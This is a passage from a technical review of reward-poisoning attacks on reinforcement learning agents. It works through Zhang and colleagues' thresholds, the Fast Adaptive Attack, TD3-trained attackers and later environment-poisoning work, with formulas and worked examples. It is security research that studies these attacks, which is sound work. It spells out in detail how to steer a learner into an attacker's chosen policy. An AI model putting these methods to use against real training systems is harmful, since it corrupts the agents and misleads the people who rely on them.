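1. Take the true values $Q^*$. In every target state, raise the values of the target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lower those of all other actions by the same amount. Call the new table $Q'$.
2. Work out the rewards for which $Q'$ would be the correct table, using the Bellman equation backwards: $R'(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q'(s',a')]$.
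3. Each time the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, add the difference between $R'(s,a)$ and the true expected reward.

To the learner, the environment seems to have the reward function $R'$, so the learner converges to $Q'$. Dividing by $1+\gamma$ keeps the perturbations within the bound, because each reward in $R'$ depends on one entry of $Q'$ and on $\gamma$ times another. If no entry moves by more than $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, no reward moves by more than $\Delta$.

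Step 1 shifts the target action relative to its rivals by $2\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ in total. The attack works if this is more than the largest gap that it has to close, which gives the third threshold:

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s}\, g(s),$$

where $s$ ranges over the target states and $g(s)$ is the true value of the best non-target action minus that of the best target action, or 0 if the target action is already better. On the chain, $\Delta_3 = 0.95 \times 0.1385 = 0.132$.

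With $\Delta = 0.2$, for example, the attacker moves each entry by 0.105. In the leftmost cell, "left" rises from 0.247 to 0.352 and "right" falls from 0.385 to 0.280, so the preference flips. To produce these values, the attacker adds 0.135 to the reward for every bump into the wall and subtracts the full 0.2 from the reward for stepping right from that cell. It also has to adjust rewards in the other cells. For instance, it subtracts 0.075 from the reward for stepping left from the second cell, to keep the extra value of the leftmost cell from carrying over to its neighbour.

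$\Delta_3$ depends on the same gap as $\Delta_2$ and is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. This factor is 19 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so for learners that look far ahead, the two thresholds leave a wide range of $\Delta$ undecided. Zhang and colleagues point out that Huang and Zhu's conditions lead to the non-adaptive attack that works with the smallest possible $\Delta$, which is the 0.103 calculated above for the chain. That attack stays the same when a larger $\Delta$ is allowed, whereas the attack built from $Q'$ makes full use of it. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack built from $Q'$ to be faster in most cases, especially when $\Delta$ is large and the learning rate is small, but they don't prove this.

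All these thresholds limit the perturbation, not the resulting reward. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the poisoned reward must also stay within a fixed range, then in some environments no change to the rewards can make the agent learn certain target policies. Researchers have since found exact conditions for when reward poisoning can succeed in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

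### Why the fixed attack is slow

Zhang and colleagues ran the non-adaptive attack on the chain 1,000 times with $\Delta = 0.2$, for 100,000 steps each. The learner spent an average of 9,430 steps without the target policy. The attack succeeds, but slowly, because the target policy leads the learner away from the one cell where the attacker needs to change the learner's choice of action.

A learner that prefers "right" in the second, third and fourth cells reaches the leftmost cell only through a run of random moves. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, it moves left with probability 0.05 at each step. Suppose it starts next to the goal and returns there whenever it reaches the goal, as in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Moving one cell to the left then takes 20 steps on average. Each further cell takes 20 steps plus 19 times as long as the one before, because the learner usually moves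 back to the right first. The three moves to the leftmost cell therefore take $20 + 400 + 7{,}620 = 8{,}040$ steps on average. This is close to the measured 9,430 steps, which suggests that most of the attack is spent waiting for the learner to reach that cell. With one more cell in the chain, the wait would be about 153,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues' general bound has the same origin. It puts the cost of the non-adaptive attack at most on the order of $L^5$, where the covering time $L$ is an upper limit on the number of steps the learner needs to try every action in every state. Under ε-greedy exploration, $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of states, and so can the bound.

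The abstract claims that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but the proof doesn't establish this. It gives an upper bound for one non-adaptive attack, and a different one might be much faster. With $\Delta$ above 0.9, for example, an attacker could make every reward on the chain negative, even the one for reaching the goal. Untried actions would still have an entry of 0 and look better than tried ones, so the learner would tend to head for unexplored cells without waiting for lucky random moves. The paper doesn't rule out a fast non-adaptive attack of this kind. In tests on chains of up to 12 cells, the number of steps needed by the best non-adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues found did grow roughly exponentially. That is reasonable evidence that such attacks are slow in practice, but they searched for attacks with TD3, which may have missed better ones.

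The measured length of an attack also depends on which steps are counted. $J$ counts a step whenever the learner has yet to adopt the target policy in some state, even if the learner is nowhere near that state. During most of the 9,430 steps, the learner was probably walking right in the other cells, as the attacker wanted. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) counts only the steps on which the learner's action differs from the target. By that measure, a wrong policy in the leftmost cell doesn't count if the learner never visits that cell. The better measure depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants a recommender to push one product to ordinary users cares about common states, while someone planting a rare failure cares about the policy in a state that may not come up for months.

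Rakhsha and colleagues also assume a different kind of learner, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. Regret is how much less reward the learner has collected than the best policy would have earned. They show that an attacker who knows the environment can always find false rewards that make the target policy the best by a chosen margin. A learner with low regret can't keep departing from that policy on a fixed share of its steps, because it would lose too much reward. So the attacker can leave the exploring to the learner, and it doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm or see its internal values. The exponential wait on the chain therefore comes as much from ε-greedy exploration as from the attack being non-adaptive.

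### The Fast Adaptive Attack

If the learner won't go to the leftmost cell by itself, an attacker that sees the Q-table can lead it there. This is the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack (FAA). It combines a rule for correcting a single update, a temporary policy that steers the learner towards one target state, and an order in which to deal with the target states.

**The correction.** Suppose the attacker currently wants the learner to choose from a set of actions $A_s$ in state $s$. Let $Q'_{t+1}$ now stand for the value that the entry for the chosen action would have after a clean update, and let $\eta$ be a small safety margin. If the learner has just taken a wanted action, the attacker adds enough reward to put it ahead of every unwanted one:

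$$\delta_t = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\Big[\max_{a\notin A_s}Q_t(s,a) - Q'_{t+1} + \eta\Big]_+.$$

If the learner has taken an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts enough to put it behind the best wanted one:

$$\delta_t = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\Big[\max_{a\in A_s}Q_t(s,a) - Q'_{t+1} - \eta\Big]_-.$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $[x]_-$ is $x$ if $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the attacker changes nothing when a clean update would already give the right order. The attacker divides by $\alpha_t$ because only a fraction $\alpha_t$ of any perturbation reaches the table. If the result is larger than $\Delta$ in magnitude, the attacker clips it to $\pm\Delta$.

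Take the first step left in the leftmost cell, where a clean update would take the entry for "left" from 0 to −0.09, as in the earlier example. With a learning rate of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, the correction is

$$\delta = \frac{0 - (-0.09) + 0.01}{0.9} \approx 0.111,$$

and the entry ends up at 0.01, just above the 0 for "right". This is the smallest push that achieves the margin, so it also limits how much false value spreads to the second cell.

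The published formula has $+\eta$ for an unwanted action, which must be a misprint for $-\eta$. If the entry for "left" is 0.01 and a clean update would take "right" to 0.35, then $-\eta$ gives a correction of −0.389 and "right" ends at 0.00, just below "left". The correction with $+\eta$ is only −0.367, which leaves "right" at 0.02, still above "left". Zhang and colleagues explain in the appendix that the unwanted action must end up strictly worse, which requires the minus sign. Two of the paper's authors repeated the misprint in their doctoral dissertations, Ma's *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (2021) and Zhang's *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (2021).

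Corrections of this kind work quickly in any state the learner visits. Each time the learner greedily picks an unwanted action, the correction ranks that action below the wanted ones, and the learner doesn't greedily pick it again. A learner that never explores therefore needs at most $|A| - 1$ visits to a state before it favours a wanted action there, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With exploration, it needs at most $|A|/(1-\varepsilon)$ visits on average, or about 2.2 on the chain.

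In the navigation task, an attacker that used these corrections to teach the target policy directly would have the same problem as the non-adaptive attack. It would quickly teach the learner to go right in the second, third and fourth cells, then wait thousands of steps for the learner to visit the leftmost one. If the learner never explored, it might never visit that cell.

FAA therefore works on one target state at a time and teaches a temporary policy that leads there by the quickest route. On the chain, it first teaches the learner to go left everywhere, although the target policy is to go right in three of the four cells. The learner then gets from the fourth cell to the leftmost in just over 3 steps on average, compared with 8,040 when it prefers to go right. There, the attacker makes it prefer the wall. It then teaches the learner to go right in the second, third and fourth cells,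 in that order, without undoing any cell it has finished. Once the whole target policy is in place, the attacker keeps correcting any update that would disrupt it.

FAA teaches the target states in order from farthest to nearest, measured from the learner's starting point. If it taught the second cell first, the learner would move right from that cell and could reach the leftmost cell only by a random move. A farther state can't lie on the shortest route to a nearer one, so teaching the farther state first doesn't block that route.

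All this requires a white-box attacker. It uses the learner's table and learning rate to calculate each correction, and it uses the transition probabilities to work out the routes.

### How fast the adaptive attack is

Zhang and colleagues prove that if $\Delta$ is so large that FAA never has to cut a correction down, its cost is at most

$$J_\infty \le \frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\left[\,k H |S| + D_\varepsilon \left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\right].$$

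Here $k$ is the number of target states and $H$ is the maximum length of an episode. $D_\varepsilon$ is the longest average travel time between any two states when the learner follows the best route but still makes its random moves.

The first term in the bracket accounts for teaching routes. For each of the $k$ target states, the attacker may have to correct every state on the route to it a few times, and each correction may take a whole episode.

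The second term covers travel time. A finished target state may send the learner in the wrong direction, and the learner then gets past it only by picking the useful action at random, which has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$. Each finished state can therefore multiply the travel time by up to $|A|/\varepsilon$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum factor is 20 for one target state, 400 for two, 160,000 for four and about $10^{13}$ for ten.

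So the bound is polynomial in the number of states only if the number of target states, $k$, grows no faster than the logarithm of $|S|$, since $20^k$ is then at most a power of $|S|$. In grid worlds with episodes no longer than a constant multiple of $|S|$, the bound becomes $|S|^2|A|$ times a factor that is exponential in $k$. Zhang and colleagues call adaptive attacks polynomial and non-adaptive ones exponential in this sense.

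The chain doesn't meet this condition. Plots in Ma's dissertation show 5 target actions on the 6-state chain and 11 on the 12-state chain, so every state except the goal is a target state. This makes $k$ equal to $|S| - 1$, and the bound for FAA is exponential too.

In practice FAA is far faster than its bound. On the five-cell chain with $\Delta = 1$, the average cost over 1,000 runs was 30.4 steps, while the factor $20^4$ in the bound is alone 160,000. On chains of 3 to 12 cells, the cost grew only in proportion to the length. The bound is so loose because it holds for any order of target states, including bad ones, and ignores FAA's rule of taking the farthest first. On the chain, this rule ensures that finished cells never block the way. Zhang and colleagues accept that the bound could probably be tightened.

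The figures of 30.4 and 9,430 steps aren't directly comparable, because FAA could use perturbations five times as large, but the difference seems too big for this to be the main reason. A larger $\Delta$ makes each visit to the leftmost cell more effective, but it doesn't make those visits more likely under the attack built from $Q'$, because the rewards still favour going right everywhere else.

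FAA isn't the best possible attack either. It teaches moves to the left that it must later reverse, and a learner that has come to prefer the wall leaves it only by a random move or when the episode ends. A TD3 attacker that started from FAA later reduced the number of steps to 13.

This speed requires a larger bound. Zhang and colleagues define $\Delta_4$ as the bound above which FAA never has to shrink a correction, but they have no formula for it. In simulation they found it to be 1 on the chain, nearly eight times $\Delta_3$ and as large as the reward at the goal. FAA needs a bound this large because it reverses a preference in a single update, whereas the non-adaptive attack builds up a small advantage over many updates.

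For the same reason, $\Delta_4$ depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose the attacker arrives after the learner has learned the true values, and the learner steps left in the leftmost cell. Closing the gap of 0.1385 with a margin of 0.01 takes a correction of $0.1485/\alpha$. That is 0.165 at the experiments' learning rate of 0.9, but 1.5 at 0.1 and 15 at 0.01. A rate of 0.9 is unusually high, and it favours an attacker that relies on single large corrections. Against a slower learner with the same $\Delta$, FAA would have to make smaller corrections over many visits, which the proof does not cover.

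## Training a TD3 attacker against Q-learning, 2020

FAA is fast, but Zhang and colleagues had to design its temporary policies, its order of target states and the size of each correction by hand. They also used TD3, a deep-RL algorithm, to search for an attack on the same learner, much as Zhang, Zhu and Lessard had used DDPG a year earlier against learners that took no actions. TD3 made FAA faster, but when it had to find an adaptive attack from scratch, it failed to complete the target policy in all four tests.

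### The attack MDP

Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a second MDP on top of the learner's. Its state is

$$\xi_t = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t, Q_t),$$

which contains the learner's latest move, the true reward for that move and the whole Q-table. The attacker's action is a perturbation $\delta_t$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and an attack policy $\phi$ is a rule that turns $\xi_t$ into $\delta_t$. One step of the attack MDP covers one full step of learning:

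1. The learner updates its table from $Q_t$ to $Q_{t+1}$, using the reward $r_t + \delta_t$.
2. The learner continues from $s_{t+1}$, or from a new starting state if the episode has ended.
3. It chooses its next action $a_{t+1}$ by the ε-greedy rule, using the new table.
4. The environment produces the next state $s_{t+2}$ and the true reward $r_{t+1}$. Together with $Q_{t+1}$, these make up the next attack state $\xi_{t+1}$.

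The perturbation enters only in the first step. Any later effect comes through the table, which determines what the learner does next and so which entries the attacker can reach. As in the 2019 model, the attacker therefore needs no record of earlier perturbations. (If the learning rate shrank over time, the attacker would also need to know the time, but in these experiments the rate is always 0.9.)

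The attack state is small for the five-cell chain, whose table has ten entries, but it grows quickly in larger environments. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves per cell has a table of 400 entries.

### A loss with partial credit

The true attack cost $J$, which adds 0 or 1 at each step, is hard to learn from. An attacker that has just started training pays 1 at almost every step whatever it does, so it can't tell which perturbations helped. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the 0-1 cost with a hinge loss:

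$$\rho(\xi_t) = \sum_{s}\big[u_t(s) - w_t(s) + \eta\big]_+.$$

The sum runs over the target states. In the learner's current table, $u_t(s)$ is the highest entry for an unwanted action in state $s$ and $w_t(s)$ is the highest for a wanted one, so the bracket measures how far the unwanted action is ahead. A target state adds nothing to the loss once the wanted action leads by at least the small margin $\eta$, so a tie still counts as a failure.

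On the five-cell chain with $\eta = 0.01$, the loss starts at 0.04, because all Q-table entries are 0 and each of the four target cells has a tie. A learner that has learned the true values without any attack goes right everywhere. The attacker wants this in three of the four cells, but in the leftmost cell "right" leads by 0.1385, so the loss is 0.1485. By this measure, the untrained learner is closer to the target policy than one that already takes the target action in three of the four cells. This makes some sense, because the loss measures how far the Q-table still has to move, and the attacker can move it only a limited distance at a time.

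Whenever the target policy doesn't hold, one or more target states each add at least $\eta$ to the loss $\rho$, so the 0-1 cost of a step is never more than $\rho/\eta$. A small total loss therefore limits $J$, but the attack with the smallest total loss need not be the fastest.

The target policy does not have to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same method could train a teacher that chooses rewards so the learner finds the optimal policy as quickly as possible.

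### The training loop

The attacker trains in simulation. It needs a working copy of both the environment and the learner, which fits the white-box threat model. (The attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper, starts without knowledge of either.) Training goes as follows:

1. Start a new learner with an all-zero table and let it make its first move. This gives the first attack state $\xi$.
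2. Feed $\xi$ to the actor network, add Gaussian noise to its output and keep the result within $\pm\Delta$. This is the perturbation $\delta$.
3. Let the learner update its table with the perturbed reward and make its next move. This gives the next attack state $\xi'$.
4. Store $(\xi, \delta, -\rho, \xi')$ in the replay buffer. The loss has a minus sign because TD3 maximises reward.
5. Draw 100 stored transitions and train both critics towards $-\rho$ plus 0.99 times the smaller of the two estimates for $\xi'$.
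6. On every second round, adjust the actor towards perturbations with a higher estimated value, and move the target networks slightly. Fujimoto and colleagues use only the first of the two critics to adjust the actor.
7. After 1,000 steps, end the episode and return to step 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker for 5,000 episodes per experiment. An episode here is presumably one attack on a new learner, since the learner's own walks to the goal are much shorter. They tested the attacker every ten episodes and kept the best of the roughly 500 versions tested. They chose the settings by grid search on a six-state chain and used them in every experiment.

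The published costs seem to come from new runs, so picking the best of 500 versions shouldn't bias them. But it does hide how stable the training was. The error bars in the plots show how much the cost varied between test runs, not how much it would vary if someone trained the attacker again.

Training is also very long compared with the attack, taking five million simulated steps to produce a best attack of 13 steps. FAA needs no training and takes about 30 steps, so TD3 saves about 17 steps per attack. If simulated steps counted the same as real ones, TD3 would need nearly 290,000 attacks to make up for its training. Simulating a learner this small takes very little compute, so the comparison matters more for large learners. The method would be useless to an attacker that had to practise on the real learner.

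### Four attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Input | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive TD3 | State, action and next state | Trained from scratch |
| Plain adaptive TD3 | The whole attack state, including the Q-table | Trained from scratch |
| FAA | The whole attack state | Designed by hand |
| FAA plus TD3 | The whole attack state | FAA, with a trained correction |

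In the combined attack, FAA calculates its usual perturbation $\delta$, TD3 adds a correction $\delta'$, and the learner receives $r + \delta + \delta'$. The paper calls this initialising TD3 from FAA, but FAA stays in place throughout and TD3 learns only the correction. It is unclear whether $\delta + \delta'$ has to stay within $\Delta$. If each part could reach $\Delta$ separately, the combined perturbation could be twice as large as FAA's, which might explain some of the attack's advantage.

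Plain adaptive TD3 appears in only one of the three sets of tests. The comparisons across values of $\Delta$ and chain lengths leave it out, so every good adaptive result in those two involves FAA.

The first tests used the five-cell chain with the bound $\Delta$ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues measured the cost over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps. Non-adaptive TD3 was slow at every setting and improved only a little as $\Delta$ grew. The adaptive attacks improved greatly, and the combined attack had a cost of 13 at $\Delta = 1$.

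That is close to the best possible result. All entries start at 0, so the learner has to update at least one entry in each of the four target cells, which takes at least four steps. Four steps are enough if the learner happens to walk straight to the wall. The attacker punishes each step to the left, which gives the untried "right" the higher value in the cell where the step began, and then rewards the bump into the wall. FAA doesn't use this shortcut because it first teaches the learner to prefer "left" in every cell. Zhang and colleagues don't describe what the correction learned to do, but a shortcut like this could explain how it more than halved the number of steps FAA needed.

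At $\Delta = 0.1$ the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive one. With this bound, the attacker can at most cancel the penalty for a move. A first bump into the wall leaves the Q-table entry for "left" at 0, the same as for an untried "right", so the attacker cannot apply the single large corrections that make FAA fast.

All the attacks cost far less than 100,000 steps at every $\Delta$, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that all of them are feasible, even below the thresholds $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$. The FAA results at $\Delta = 0.2$ and $0.5$ are convincing evidence that $\Delta_4$ is stricter than necessary. At $\Delta = 0.1$ the conclusion probably goes too far, because the target policy can last on this chain only if $\Delta$ is above about 0.103, as calculated earlier. A learner that holds the target policy leaves the leftmost cell by a random move and then takes about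 8,000 steps to return. It therefore returns only about a dozen times in 100,000 steps, so the false preference has few chances to wear off.

The second set of experiments varied the length of the chain, using 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with $\Delta = 2$, twice the reward at the goal. The number of steps that FAA and the combined attack took grew in proportion to the chain's length. According to the plots in Zhang's dissertation, both stayed within about 200 steps even on the longest chain. The number of steps for non-adaptive TD3 followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means it grew exponentially.

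However, the cost grew much more slowly than it would if the attacker just waited for the learner to wander to the far end, which would multiply the cost by about 19 for each extra state. In these tests the cost can't be below 2 on the three-state chain or above 100,000 on the 12-state one, so it grew by a factor of at most 3.3 per extra state on average. TD3 must have found non-adaptive attacks that work better than waiting, perhaps by making every reward negative, which a $\Delta$ of 2 allows.

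Better non-adaptive attacks may still exist. Training episodes lasted only 1,000 steps, and the attacker discounted its future rewards by 1% per step, so an attack that succeeded after several thousand steps would have looked hardly better during training than one that never succeeded.

### Where plain TD3 failed

The third set is an ablation study, which compares the full method with versions that lack some part. Zhang and colleagues ran plain TD3, FAA and the combined attack on four tasks, with 20 test runs each, and counted how many target actions the learner had adopted at each step. Two tasks used the 6-state and 12-state chains, and the other two used a 10 × 10 grid in which each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker tried to make the learner follow 9 arrows on the grid in one task, and those 9 plus 9 more in the other.

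Plain TD3 never achieved all the target actions in any of the four tasks. FAA and the combined attack succeeded, and the combined attack always outperformed plain TD3.

The combined attack improved on FAA mainly where FAA's design suited the task poorly. In both grid tasks, the arrows form a path, so a learner that starts at the beginning and adopts each target action in turn reaches the next target state without further steering. FAA always begins with the target state farthest from the learner's starting point. That target state is the top-left cell in both tasks. The path in the 9-arrow task starts there, so FAA was already efficient and TD3 added little. In the 18-arrow task, the top-left cell is in the middle of the path, and FAA needed about 1,000 steps while the combined attack needed about 500.

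Zhang and colleagues suspect plain TD3 failed because it explores poorly. It explores by adding random noise to each perturbation, and when target states are few and far apart, this noise may never lead the learner to all of them. The attacker then learns to control only the states the learner visits often. In the combined attack, FAA leads the learner to every target state from the start, so the replay buffer contains the experience plain TD3 lacks.

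Poor exploration is a convincing explanation, but the sparseness of the target states can't be the main reason on the chains, where every cell except the goal is a target state and plain TD3 still failed. The failure seems to depend on how hard a target state is to reach once the attacker has taught the learner what to do in the others. On a chain, an attacker can quickly reduce its loss by teaching the learner to go right in the cells near its starting point, but this keeps the learner from reaching the leftmost cell. To get the learner there, the attacker would have to make a consistent series of perturbations that first increase the loss, and random noise that changes direction at every step is unlikely to produce one.

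TD3's improvements over DDPG don't help the attacker much in finding a long sequence of perturbations. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes how a deterministic policy can settle on a peak in the critic's estimates and explore other actions too little. The noise that TD3 uses when it trains the critics only smooths the choice of a single perturbation. Switching to another algorithm wouldn't necessarily help either. The thesis lists a successor to TD3, called TD7, but notes that none of the methods it discusses has consistently outperformed the others.

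Plain TD3 failed because its search did not find the good attacks that were available. Its input includes everything that FAA uses to calculate its perturbations, so in principle its network could have learned to imitate FAA. It could also have learned the non-adaptive attack, which does not depend on the Q-table. After five million steps it had learned neither, even on the six-state chain on which Zhang and colleagues had tuned the settings.

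Plain TD3 might have succeeded after the point where the plots in Zhang's dissertation end. They cover at most 200 steps on the chains and 1,000 on the grid, and non-adaptive attacks could take thousands of steps to succeed. But plain TD3 clearly didn't find a fast attack, even with the Q-table, which it was given for that purpose.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, deep RL improved a fast attack that already worked, sometimes by a factor of two, and found slow non-adaptive attacks from scratch. It didn't find a fast adaptive attack without a hand-made one to start from. They conclude in the body of the paper that TD3 on its own can't produce an effective attack, but their abstract doesn't make this limit clear. It claims more broadly that an attacker can find effective reward-poisoning attacks using state-of-the-art deep RL.

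### A mismatch between the loss and the goal

Discounting may be a problem as well as exploration. Zhang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the smallest total loss over an unlimited run, with every step counting equally, but the TD3 attacker discounts future losses by a factor of 0.99 per step. A loss has 37% of its original weight after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. At the start of the 18-arrow task, the attacker's estimates would therefore barely differ between finishing after 500 steps and after 1,000. The combined attack still found the faster route, perhaps because it could shorten each part of the journey separately.

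Discounting also limits the penalty for abandoning a target state. Under the true cost $J$, an attacker that never teaches one of the target states has an infinite cost. Under the hinge loss, a state that the learner never visits has two tied entries and adds only $\eta$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, never fixing that state adds a total of $\eta/(1-0.99) = 100\eta$.

Suppose an attacker on the 12-state chain has taught every target cell except the leftmost, which the learner hasn't visited. To lead the learner there by FAA's method, the attacker has to make it prefer "left" in the other ten cells, and each of those cells then adds at least $\eta$ per step to the attacker's loss. Once the learner prefers the wall, it stays there for about 20 steps on average, unless the episode ends first. Those steps alone add about $200\eta$, or roughly $150\eta$ after discounting, so the attacker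 would have a lower loss if it left the last cell alone. On the five-cell chain, only three cells would have the wrong preference, so the same wait would add about $60\eta$ and the detour could still be worthwhile.

So even an attacker that explored well could have reason to stop short of the full target policy. This calculation applies only to an attacker that has already taught the other cells and has found no better route than FAA's. An attacker that teaches the cells in a better order from the start avoids the problem, and the combined attack completed the target policy on the 12-state chain under the same loss. Still, better exploration might not be enough on long chains without a discount factor closer to 1, which tends to make the critic harder to train.

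Another possible mismatch is that the actor's training objective includes an L2 penalty with a weight of 50, which appears to discourage large perturbations. $J$ doesn't depend on the size of perturbations, so an attacker optimized only for speed would not need to limit them. The penalty may have made training more stable, since the grid search selected it, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results without it.

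### Attacking a deep Q-network

Zhang and colleagues generalise the attack MDP beyond tabular learners by replacing $Q_t$ with an internal state $\theta_t$, which must contain everything that determines how the learner acts and how it learns from its latest move and the perturbed reward. For a DQN learner, $\theta_t$ consists of the network's weights and all the transitions in its replay buffer. The buffer matters because it stores poisoned rewards, and the learner may train on them again long after the attacker perturbed them.

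The experiment used CartPole, a standard test in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner earns 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. A DQN learner first trained without interference until it could balance the pole for all 200 steps. The attacker then began altering the rewards as the learner continued to train. The attack was untargeted, meaning that the attacker was trained only to make the learner perform badly. Its loss was the total reward that the learner's current policy would earn in a separate evaluation.

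For comparison, a simple attacker added −1.1 to every reward. This changed the reward for each step from 1 to −0.1, so the learner did best by letting the pole fall as soon as possible instead of balancing it. The learner's performance still fell much faster under the TD3 attack.

TD3 succeeded here without help from FAA, which can't handle a DQN learner because it calculates its corrections from individual Q-table entries. But the task lacks the difficulty that made plain TD3 fail on the chains and the grid. There are many ways to drop a pole, so the attacker doesn't have to steer the learner to rarely visited states and teach it a specific action in each. The result therefore doesn't show that TD3 could install a chosen policy in a DQN learner.

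Zhang and colleagues also made the learner much simpler by freezing all of its network except the last layer. This made the attacker's input smaller, but the learner could then change only how it weighted the features it had already learned, not how it represented the position of the cart and pole. The test doesn't show whether a learner with its full network trainable would be easier to corrupt, because more of it can change, or harder, because the attacker has more to track.

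The description of the comparison omits the value of $\Delta$, so the TD3 attacker may have been able to use larger perturbations than the constant −1.1. It also leaves unclear whether the attacker saw the learner's replay buffer. If the attacker did not see the buffer, the attack state would leave out some of the effects of earlier perturbations, and the attacker's problem would not strictly be an MDP.

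The experiment, which Zhang and colleagues call a relatively simple example, covers one learner in one environment. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zeng and Singh tested their own attacks on several deep-RL algorithms, including DQN, across a range of control tasks, but those attacks don't use information about the learner's internals.

### The attacker's state grows with the learner

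As the frozen layers suggest, a white-box attacker that takes the whole learner as its input has a learning problem that grows with the learner. A small DQN for CartPole with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 4,600 weights and biases, of which 130 are in the last layer. A replay buffer of 10,000 transitions adds about 100,000 numbers, because each transition contains two states of four numbers each, an action and a reward. Margiotta and colleagues had the same problem with a much simpler learner.

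Training also becomes slower because every step of the attacker's training includes a full update of the learner. CartPole adds a further delay because the attacker's loss requires an estimate of how well the learner performs after each update. Even one evaluation episode of up to 200 steps per update could add a billion simulation steps over five million training steps.

An attacker can adapt to the learner without using all of its internal state. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a wireless-network study, the attacker has white-box knowledge but follows a fixed rule based on a single number. When the learner's estimated value exceeds a threshold, a sign that it has been doing well, the attacker flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it. This rule needs no training and works the same way for learners of any size, but it can only make the learner perform worse. To install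 a chosen policy, an attacker needs to know which of the learner's preferences still differ from that policy, and a single measure of performance doesn't contain that information.

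## Trained attackers with less knowledge or other means, 2021 to 2024

Zhang and colleagues' TD3 attacker needs to know how the environment works, which algorithm the learner uses and what is in the learner's Q-table. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers dropped some of these requirements, though rarely all of them. Most also had their attackers change the environment's dynamics or another agent's behaviour instead of the reward, so the results bear on reward poisoning only indirectly. Many of these papers call an attacker "black-box" because it knows little about the learner, even though it has a perfect model of the environment.

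### Poisoning without a model of the environment

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. It attacks policy-gradient learners, which adjust the weights of a policy network directly instead of deriving a policy from action values. The learner collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy and discards the batch. The attacker sees each batch before the update and can alter its rewards, states or actions. Because the attacker can't run the environment itself, it has to learn about the environment from the learner's experience.

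The attacker can poison at most $C$ batches, and the total change to each batch cannot exceed $\epsilon$. It therefore has to decide which batches to poison and how.

To decide how, the attacker trains a critic on the unaltered batches. This gives it a better estimate of the true values than the learner has, since the learner sees the poisoned data. If the aim is to make the learner perform badly, the attacker looks for changes that minimise

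$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac{\check\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\,\big(G-\tilde V(s)\big)\right].$$

Here $G$ is the discounted true reward that followed action $a$, and $\tilde V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of what usually follows from state $s$. The fraction compares how often the poisoned next policy $\check\pi$ and the current policy $\pi_k$ choose the action. The expression is low when the next policy favours actions that turned out worse than usual. The attacker predicts $\check\pi$ by applying the learner's update rule to the altered batch. It then improves the alteration by projected gradient descent, taking small steps that lower the expression and pulling the changes back within $\epsilon$ whenever they exceed it.

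This attacker is only partly learned. Its critic is a trained network, but the attacker computes the perturbations afresh for each batch instead of using a trained policy to choose them. It optimizes only one update ahead. The critic's estimates account for rewards later in an episode, but not for how later updates will build on this one.

To decide which batches to poison, the attacker computes the next policy with and without the poison and measures how far apart the two are. It poisons the batch if this gap ranks high enough among the gaps so far. With 15 poisonings left for 50 remaining batches, for example, the gap has to be in the top 30%. Sun and colleagues derive this rule from the stability radius of an update, the smallest change to the batch that can shift the next policy by more than some amount $\delta$. They prove a limit on how much a perturbation smaller than this radius can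 reduce the learner's return. The proof doesn't show that a large shift in the policy does a lot of harm, so the rule is a heuristic, supported by experiments.

Sun and colleagues tested four policy-gradient algorithms on five simulated control tasks, averaging over ten random seeds. Choosing which batches to poison by vulnerability beat choosing them at random in almost all cases. Perturbing rewards in random directions often did little and sometimes helped the learner.

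They also installed a target policy on two of the tasks, CartPole and LunarLander, whether they altered rewards, states or actions. But the target was to go right in every state, which is probably one of the easiest policies to teach, because every batch offers chances to reward it. They measured success by the share of actions taken that matched the target, so rarely visited states, which were the main obstacle on the chain, hardly counted.

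Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks harder than targeted ones when the attacker doesn't know the environment, because the attacker must first find out which behaviour is worst. This is true if the attacker wants the lowest possible return, but not if any clearly bad policy is enough.

### Changing the terrain instead of the reward

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, also trained an attacker with deep RL, but theirs changes the environment instead of the reward. They argue that outsiders often can't reach the reward. For instance, a robot may calculate its reward from sensors inside its body, while outsiders can still change its surroundings.

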